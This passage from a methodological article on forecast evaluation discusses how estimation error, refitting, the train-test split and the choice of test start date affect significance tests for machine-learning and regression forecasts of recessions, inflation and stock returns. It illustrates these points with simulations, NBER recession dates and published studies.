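| Simulated data | Training–test split | 1,000 observations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant predictors rise from 5 to 50 | 50–50 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| | 80–20 | 93.0% | 78.4% | 37.4% |
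| 15 relevant, all predictors nearly alike | 50–50 | 46.6% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| | 80–20 | 82.4% | 64.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 relevant, independent predictors | 50–50 | 75.8% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| | 80–20 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

In the first two cases, more data made the intervals worse. Escanciano and Parra recommend the 80–20 split for accurate intervals, but it restores the right coverage only when the lasso learns quickly. For their own test of whether exchange rates are predictable at all, they recommend an equal split instead, because a longer test period has more power to detect weak patterns. In the unemployment study by Chi and colleagues, which has 780 months of data, an 80–20 split would start the test period in 2012, after the financial crisis.

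The proofs cover the fixed scheme and stationary data. Escanciano and Parra expect that the results could extend to expanding and rolling windows, and they leave structural breaks for future research. For neural networks, even with independent observations, the true relation must have more derivatives than there are predictors. With 130 predictors, it would need more than 130 derivatives, which is implausibly smooth for an economic relation.

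### Refitting at every forecast date

Quaini's *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (November 2026) relaxes the assumptions of a single fit and a zero-mean score. The researcher can refit the model at every evaluation date and evaluate it with a different loss from the one used in training, but the target is still the accuracy at the ideal weights.

Suppose an economist trains a model by squared error to give the probability of a recession, but then judges it by a loss that counts squared errors in recession months five times as heavily. If the true probability is 0.25 and the model gives 0.26, the estimation error improves the model's score, lowering its expected loss by about 0.015, because this loss penalizes understating the risk more than overstating it.

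Quaini's correction cancels this effect. For a model trained by squared error, the corrected loss is

$$L(y,f)+a(x)\,(y-f),$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $a(x)$ the slope of the expected evaluation loss at the ideal forecast. In the recession example the slope is −1.5. The added term has an expected value of $-1.5\times(0.25-0.26)=0.015$, which offsets the false gain. Only squares and products of estimation errors remain, so the model can learn more slowly without invalidating the test. For recession probabilities a formula gives the slope, while for the lasso Quaini estimates it with a second regression.

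Refitting raises a further problem, because an outcome used to score one forecast is later used to train the model that makes another. Quaini therefore leaves a gap between the end of each training sample and the forecasts that use it. In the lasso simulations, the gap would be 18 periods for a test of 180 forecasts. With monthly data, that gap would exclude the latest year and a half of observations from training at every forecast origin.

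Quaini simulated pairs of lasso models that were equally accurate at their ideal weights, with 32 coefficients each and a training window as long as the test period. Quaini trained the models on all periods but evaluated them only on periods in one of two states, as if a researcher scored forecasts only in recessions. A valid test at the 5% level should reject equal accuracy 5% of the time.

| Refitting schedule | Number of forecasts | Ordinary test | Corrected test |
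|---|---|---|---|
| Once, five times or every 25 dates | 1,000 | 33.0–35.1% | 7.2–7.4% |
| Once, five times or every 25 dates | 500 | 35.3–39.6% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Every date | 500 | 36.4% | 5.2% |

How often the model was refitted made little difference to either test. The last row uses only 250 simulations, while the other settings use 1,000 each, so it does not show that refitting at every date is better.

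The correction works less well when the model learns poorly. With half as much training data, the corrected test rejected 9.9–13.2% of the time, depending on the number of predictors. With 256 predictors and a different rule for choosing the penalties, it rejected 47.1% of the time, slightly more than the ordinary test's 44.4%. For neural networks, the correction lowered the rejection rate from 14.7% to 7.8% in a test of 1,000 forecasts, but each training window had 4,000 observations, equivalent to 333 years of monthly data. The correction also reduced the test's power. After Quaini adjusted both tests to the same rate of false alarms, the corrected test detected one real difference in accuracy 17.8% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the ordinary test.

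Quaini's general theorem applies to any model fitted only to past data, including one fitted on an expanding window. The specific results for the lasso and neural networks use training windows of constant length, and all the theory assumes stationary data.

### Sharpe ratios

Investment studies often report a Sharpe ratio instead of an average loss, and estimation error affects the Sharpe ratio too. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, also from November 2026, applies a similar correction to portfolios that depend on forecast returns. Its target is the Sharpe ratio that the same portfolio rule would achieve if the investor knew the true expected returns. The method allows fixed, rolling and expanding windows.

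In the simulations, a network learned from 420 months of data and chose positions over the next 360 months. The ordinary test of a strategy that times the whole market rejected a true null hypothesis 6.9–10.5% of the time with 50 stocks and 34.0–54.4% with 500. The corrected test's rejection rate stayed between 4.5% and 7.4%. Adding stocks made the ordinary test worse because it reduced the random noise in the market's return but not the forecast error that all the stocks share.

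The researchers then forecast US stock returns from 1987 to 2021 with the expanding window and annual re-tuning of Gu and colleagues. All nine strategies for timing the S&P 500 had Sharpe ratios significantly above zero in the ordinary test, but only six did after the correction. For the network with two hidden layers, the Sharpe ratio fell only from 0.492 to 0.487, while its standard error rose from 0.196 to 0.273. For a simple regression on three predictors, the t-statistic rose from 2.55 to 3.59. None of the timing strategies significantly beat a passive index under either test, but the strongest portfolios that bought some stocks and sold others did, even after the correction.

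### What these tests leave out

None of these tests covers a repeated search over specifications in an economy with structural breaks. White's reality check accounts for a search, but it does not remove the estimation risk of flexible models. The corrections for flexible models assume that the relation between predictors and outcome is stable. After a lasting break the ideal weights change, so there is no longer a single accuracy to estimate. Quaini cites a 2026 test by Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga that can detect temporary advantages by examining short stretches of the test period, but it is not designed for a search over specifications.

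Freezing the specification before the test avoids the search problem, but comparing a flexible model with a nested benchmark is still difficult, even without a structural break. Quaini gives the example of a regression on one useless predictor, compared with a forecast of zero. The regression's estimates converge as fast as the theory requires, but the test statistic still does not follow a normal distribution, because the two models give the same forecast at their ideal weights. Macroeconomic studies make this kind of comparison whenever they test whether a network beats the historical average.

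Where no theory applies, a researcher can estimate the rate of false alarms with the kind of audit Nikolopoulos proposes, which runs the whole procedure on simulated data with nothing to predict. To cover structural breaks, the researcher would have to make the outcome's average or volatility shift partway through each simulated history. In the 600-month example, each history takes 3,780 fits, so 200 histories take 756,000. That is practical for penalised regressions but takes a lot of computation for networks, and the result holds only for the kinds of break simulated.

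## How the initial window decides which economic periods are tested

The researcher chooses when the test period starts, and significance tests treat that period as fixed. Starting later gives the first models more training data, but it leaves fewer forecasts to evaluate, and the test period may not include a recession.

### Starting dates in US data since 1960

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official dates of US recessions by identifying the months in which economic activity peaks and reaches its trough. Under NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession begins in the month after the peak and ends with the trough month. Activity peaked in January 1980 and reached its trough in July 1980, so that recession lasted six months, from February to July.

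The table applies the dates in NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* to monthly data from February 1960 to December 2024, the span that Chi and colleagues use. All forecasts are one month ahead.

| First month forecast | Months of data at the first forecast | Forecasts | Recessions in the test | Recession months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 240 | 539 | 6 | 58 |
| January 1990 | 359 | 420 | 4 | 36 |
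| January 2000 | 479 | 300 | 3 | 28 |
| January 2012 | 623 | 156 | 1 | 2 |
| September 2020 | 727 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row has no recession because the latest one ended in April 2020, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*.

Starting the forecasts early adds more estimation error to a large model than to a small one. In a regression with ten predictors and no penalty, estimation noise raises the expected squared error by 4.4% of the noise variance at the first forecast in 1980 and by 2.1% in January 2000. With 130 predictors, the figures are 120% and 37%. A later start leaves fewer forecasts, and the standard error of the average loss is about a third larger with 300 forecasts than with 539. *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016) cites an estimate that it typically takes more than 100 forecasts to show that one model is significantly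 better than another. A test that starts in September 2020 has about half that number.

### Regimes in the validation period

When the specification is frozen, the end of the validation period matters as much as the date of the first forecast, because the search selects the settings that worked best under the conditions up to then. Three recessions covered 30 of the 239 months between February 1980 and December 1999. Of those 30 months, 22 came before the end of 1982, when the models had at most 273 months of data. Most of the evidence on how each setting performs in a recession therefore came from the models trained on the least data.

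A specification chosen on those two decades was not tested during a pandemic or with short-term interest rates near zero, a level the Federal Reserve first set in December 2008. If the researcher had started validation in 1990 to train the models on more data, the search would have covered one recession, which lasted eight months.

Recessions are so rare that using even one for validation leaves noticeably fewer for a clean test. Chi and colleagues use three of the six recessions since 1980 to choose the settings and the other three to measure accuracy.

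### A shock inside the first training window

If a researcher starts the test after a fixed proportion of the sample, an extreme period can fall within the training data. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) compares six kinds of model for Canadian inflation on 172 months of data, from January 2012 to April 2026. The Phillips curve is the relation between unemployment and inflation. The first training window covers the first 60% of the sample and ends in August 2020. Unemployment reached its highest rate in the sample, 14.3%, in the first months of the pandemic, so the models had trained on that spike before their first scored forecast.

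Agyekum says the test period spans the COVID-19 shock, the inflation surge and the disinflation that followed. But Agyekum dates the shock from March to December 2020, and the test includes only the last four of those ten months. If the first window had been half of the sample, it would have ended in February 2019 and the test would have included the whole shock.

At a horizon of twelve months, boosted trees had a root mean squared error of 0.94 percentage points, compared with 3.32 for ARIMA. Both models forecast the rise and fall of inflation using training data that already included a pandemic, so the result gives no evidence of how either would have performed in March 2020, when the training data contained nothing similar.

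Agyekum also reports, from a model fitted to the full sample, that once unemployment exceeds about 10%, inflation falls more steeply as unemployment rises. In the sample, unemployment was that high only during the 2020 shock, mostly before the test period begins, so the forecast scores provide little evidence for or against this finding.

With a short sample, there may be no good date to start testing. *The Cost of a Free Lunch* (2026), a study of US derivatives markets since the financial crisis, holds out each calendar year in turn and trains on all the others. The stated reason is that an expanding window would leave too few independent yearly test periods. This design tests every year, including the pandemic year, but the models for early years train on later ones, so the scores do not show how well a forecaster would have done at the time.

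### Searching for a favourable starting date

Researchers usually choose when a test begins by rule of thumb. Some train on the first 20 years, others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing, and one econometrics textbook advises readers to "Pick a date near the end of the sample". Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, collect these examples and ask what happens if researchers try several dates and report the best result.

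One simulation study compares a regression with a smaller one that it nests, re-estimating both on an expanding window. In the simulations, the larger regression's extra predictors are useless. For every forecast starting point between 10% and 90% of the sample, the study computes the p-value of the usual test for nested models and keeps the smallest. The table shows how often that smallest p-value looks significant.

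| Significance level of the test | One useless predictor | Five useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

In the abstract of an earlier draft, Hansen and Timmermann (2011) describe the rejection rate as more than tripling. That is about right for one predictor at the 5% level but understates the increase for five. They add that no single researcher has to do the searching. If a field has tried many dates and kept those that gave interesting results, that search also affects the results of anyone who follows the convention.

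Searching among late starting dates raises the false rejection rate the most. Trying only the starting points between 80% and 90% of the sample, which run from about 2012 to mid-2018 in the US data above, produces a false rejection more than 10% of the time. This is probably because moving the start from 80% to 90% of the sample discards half of the test months, while moving it from 10% to 20% discards only a ninth. Results from late starting dates therefore differ more from one another, which makes them more like separate attempts.

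When the extra predictors do help, the smallest p-value usually comes from an early start. Let $\rho$ be the share of the sample before the test begins. Hansen and Timmermann rescale the statistic so that its distribution under the null hypothesis doesn't depend on $\rho$. A real effect of a given size then shifts the rescaled statistic in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. This factor is 0.83 for a test that starts in February 1980, 0.62 for January 2000 and 0.26 for September 2020, so the last test would have less than a third of the first one's signal. The calculation assumes that the predictors' coefficients never change. If they do, tests with different starting dates measure different effects.

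Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that accounts for the search over starting points by comparing the smallest p-value with a stricter threshold. They use p-values because the scale of the raw statistic varies with the starting point, so its maximum would favour some dates over others. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% for significance at the 5% level, and with two, below 1.1%. For three or more, the paper gives a threshold below 0.1%. This conflicts with the simulations in the table, where a search at the 1% level rejected 5.5% of the time with five predictors, which implies a threshold just under 1%.

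### Two applications: stock returns and inflation

Hansen and Timmermann forecast monthly S&P 500 returns with data from January 1926 to December 2010, and let the test begin in any month from July 1934 to May 2002. Their first predictor is the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Tests that begin between the early 1950s and the early 1970s repeatedly give p-values below 5–10%, while earlier and later starts give no significant results. The smallest p-value is 0.034, but it rises above 10% after adjusting for the search over start dates, so the evidence for the default spread is no longer significant.

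The dividend yield does better, with a smallest p-value below 0.001 that remains significant after the adjustment. The evidence for it is strongest when the test starts in the mid-1930s or the late 1990s, so a researcher who tried only start dates in between would have found it weaker.

One paper uses data from 1960 to 2007 to test whether four common factors from 131 economic series improve on a regression that forecasts US inflation from only its last two months. The p-value is close to one for the earliest starting dates but falls sharply for tests that begin after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in 1979. Anyone who started the test in the 1980s could have concluded that the factors help. The paper gives the smallest p-value as 0.023 in one place and 0.018 in another, and neither is significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the search over starting dates.

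Hansen and Timmermann suspected that the change in policy had altered the relation, so they repeated the exercise on data since 1983. The smallest p-value was then 0.035, which was again not significant after the adjustment. The second test covers only the later period and uses fewer data, so it could easily have missed a weak but real effect.

### Tests that use every window

Even a researcher who picks one date in advance, without searching over others, may pick one that hides a real effect. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address both this problem and searching by computing the test statistic for every initial window from 15% to 85% of the sample. They then use either the largest statistic or the average, with critical values that account for the repeated testing.

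Their tests cover fixed, rolling and expanding schemes, and the choice of window has a different effect in each. Changing the length of a rolling window changes the weights behind every forecast and the date of the first one, while changing the initial length of an expanding window changes only that date.

In simulations with 200 observations and rolling windows, Inoue and Rossi found that a researcher who tried every window length from 30 to 170 would falsely reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying only a handful of lengths still raised the rate above 13%. When they simulated predictors that became useful partway through the sample, tests with a single arbitrary window often missed the effect, and their new tests tended to detect it more often.

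They apply the method to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, with a forecast of no change as the benchmark. With a single window of 120 months, a model that uses inflation and the output gap beat the benchmark only for Canada and the United Kingdom. Allowing for many windows gave much stronger evidence of predictability, mostly from short windows, so correcting for a search over windows does not always weaken a result. The success of short windows also suggests that the relations were unstable, and an expanding window adapts slowly to such changes.

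Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, found that the critical values of Inoue and Rossi work badly for stock returns. In 1,200 months of simulated data modelled on the dividend–price ratio, the test that uses the largest statistic rejected a true null hypothesis 13.25% of the time at the 5% level, and the test that uses the average rejected it 9.81% of the time. The tabulated critical values do not allow for the ratio's slow changes or for the close relationship between its shocks and the shocks in returns. Kolev and Karapandza instead generated 9,999 artificial histories with these properties and no predictability, and measured how large the statistic became by chance.

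One study tested 21 predictors of US stock returns, starting the forecasts at every date between 5% and 95% of the way through the sample. For almost any predictor, some starting dates made returns look predictable and others did not. A joint test across all 21 predictors and starting dates rejects the hypothesis that nothing predicts returns, contrary to what Goyal and Welch concluded. Nearly all the measures of investor sentiment failed, except the share of equity in new issues.

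The new tests broadly agreed with ordinary full-sample tests, so splitting the sample added little for a linear regression. A penalised network has no equally simple full-sample test, and its hyperparameter search has to stop at some date, so researchers who use such models still need to choose when the test period starts.

Brooks and colleagues remove the choice by starting at the earliest possible date, as soon as the regression has enough observations to estimate its coefficients. The first forecasts are then very noisy, so they weight the squared errors. One of their schemes uses

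$$w_t\propto\frac{1}{1+x_{t+1}'(X_t'X_t)^{-1}x_{t+1}},$$

where $X_t$ holds the predictors for all months up to $t$ and $x_{t+1}$ those for the month being forecast. The denominator is the variance of the forecast error relative to the noise variance. For a model that forecasts the average of past outcomes, the weight before rescaling is $t/(t+1)$, or a half after one month and 92% after twelve. In simulations with small samples, weighting of this kind picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual late start with equal weights.

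Brooks and colleagues say that they have no proof that the weights are optimal. The denominator is also large when the predictors take values far from anything in the training data, as they did in spring 2020, so the scheme gives little weight to some of the months that forecasters care about most. The scheme also doesn't suit a frozen specification, because starting the test at the earliest possible date leaves no earlier months for choosing the settings.

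Researchers can also draw the date when testing starts at random from the available window, which is one of the methods that Cerqueira and colleagues compare. This stops them from favouring a convenient date, but a random date can still fall just after a recession.

### Long test periods and the 80–20 rule

Hansen and Timmermann argue for starting the test early, which seems to contradict Escanciano and Parra's advice to keep 80% of the data for training when a flexible model learns slowly. In the US data, keeping 80% for training means the test starts in January 2012 and includes only one recession, which lasted two months.

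The advice differs because the tests address different questions. Hansen and Timmermann test whether the extra coefficients in a small regression are zero. Their critical values account for the noise in the estimated weights, so the researcher has no reason to leave out the early forecasts, and each one included makes a real effect easier to detect.

Escanciano and Parra want a confidence interval for a model's expected loss at its ideal weights. Estimation error pushes the average test loss above that level, and a longer test narrows the interval but leaves it centred on a number that is too high. For an unpenalised regression on 50 predictors with normally distributed noise, re-estimated every month, the excess is about 2.1 standard errors if the test starts in February 1980, 1.1 if it starts in January 2000, and 0.7 if it starts in January 2012. A nominal 95% interval would contain the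 expected loss at the ideal weights about 46%, 81% and 90% of the time, respectively.

The difference between the two questions also explains why Escanciano and Parra prefer a longer test period for exchange rates. Their test measures the covariance between the outcomes and a machine-learning model's forecasts. If the outcomes are unpredictable, this covariance is zero on average however badly the model is trained, so poor training can make the test miss a pattern but cannot create one.

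### Results for many starting dates

With an expanding window, a researcher can easily show how much the test's starting date matters. The weights for June 2005 come from all the data before that month, so the forecast is the same whether the test starts in 1980 or 2000. A single run from the earliest starting date therefore gives the results for all later starting dates, and the researcher can plot the average gain over the benchmark, or its p-value, against the starting date. Kolev and Karapandza recommend publishing such a plot, covering every possible split.

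With a frozen specification, the plot must begin where validation ends, because the researcher used the earlier months to choose the settings. To show earlier starts fairly, the researcher must choose the settings again for each start date, using only the months before it. This requires no new training if the forecasts from every candidate specification were stored.

A cumulative loss-difference plot, which Goyal and Welch used for stock returns, contains even more information. It shows

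$$C_t=\sum_{s=s_0}^{t}\big(L^{\text{benchmark}}_s-L^{\text{model}}_s\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the first test month and $L_s$ the loss in month $s$. The line rises when the model is more accurate than the benchmark and falls when it is less accurate. The change in height between two dates is the model's total gain over that stretch, so a reader can check any sub-period without asking for another table.

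Suppose a model gains 0.10 on the benchmark in every recession month and loses 0.01 in every other month. From January 2000 to December 2024, it gains 2.80 over the 28 recession months and loses 2.72 over the other 272, so its average gain is almost zero. With the same forecasts, the average gain would have been 0.015 a month if the test had ended in June 2009, and the average loss would have been 0.009 a month if it had started in July 2009. A plot of the cumulative gain would climb in 2001 and 2008–09, rise slightly in 2020, and decline slowly in between.

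### Scores by regime

Agyekum's study reports accuracy separately for four periods, which are the months before the pandemic, the pandemic shock, the inflation surge and the disinflation. At the one-month horizon, the random forest's root mean squared error was 1.48 percentage points during the surge and 0.49 during the disinflation, compared with 0.58 and 0.36 for ARIMA. A single average would have hidden how much less accurate the random forest was when inflation moved quickly.

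The study also names the best model for each combination of period and horizon, and marks a combination "insufficient data" if it has fewer than three forecasts. Seven of the 16 combinations are marked this way, including all four for the years before the pandemic. Marking them is good practice, but a minimum of three forecasts is very low. The study names ARIMA the best model for the pandemic shock at one month, with an error of 0.236 against 0.243 for boosted trees, based on at most four forecasts.

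Researchers also choose the boundaries between regimes, usually with hindsight. Agyekum set them at well-known turning points and compared them with breaks that an algorithm found in the data. One of these breaks fell within a month of the chosen start of the inflation surge, but another fell in January 2024, in the middle of the disinflation period. Using that boundary would have changed the scores for the last period.

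Official recession dates have the same problem, because the NBER announces them months after the fact. A researcher can use them to describe when a model did well, but a forecaster could not have used them to switch models at the time.

Scoring only recession months also favours pessimistic models. A model that predicts rising unemployment every month will look accurate in months chosen because the economy was shrinking, but it will do badly in expansions, so reporting scores for both exposes the problem. Researchers can instead group forecasts by conditions known at the forecast origin, such as whether unemployment had risen over the previous three months, because a forecaster could have grouped them the same way at the time.

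### Three recessions are three observations

Of the 28 recession months since 2000, 18 belong to the 2007–09 recession, eight to the 2001 recession and two to the 2020 recession. An average over the 28 months therefore mostly reflects performance during the financial crisis. Months within one recession share a cause and a policy response, so a model that forecasts the first few months well will probably forecast the rest well too.

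Suppose a model's average monthly gain was 0.02 in the 2001 recession, 0.10 in 2007–09 and 0.06 in 2020. If the monthly gains have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the researcher treats the 28 recession months as independent, their mean of 0.074 has a t-statistic of 2.6, above the 5% threshold of 2.05. If the researcher treats each recession as one observation, the mean of the three gains is 0.06 and the t-statistic is again 2.6. But with three observations the threshold is 4.30, so the result is not significant.

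The second calculation comes closer to estimating how the model will do in the next recession, which is what a forecaster needs. It is still crude, because three numbers are too few to show whether gains are normally distributed or whether the pandemic belongs with the other two recessions. Giving each recession its own row, with the number of months beside its gain, is probably the honest way to report the results.

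Starting earlier adds only a few more recessions. Going back to February 1980 brings the total to six, but Chi and colleagues' design uses three of those to choose the settings. Since 1945, troughs have been about 75 months apart on average, so waiting for ten more recessions would take roughly 60 years.
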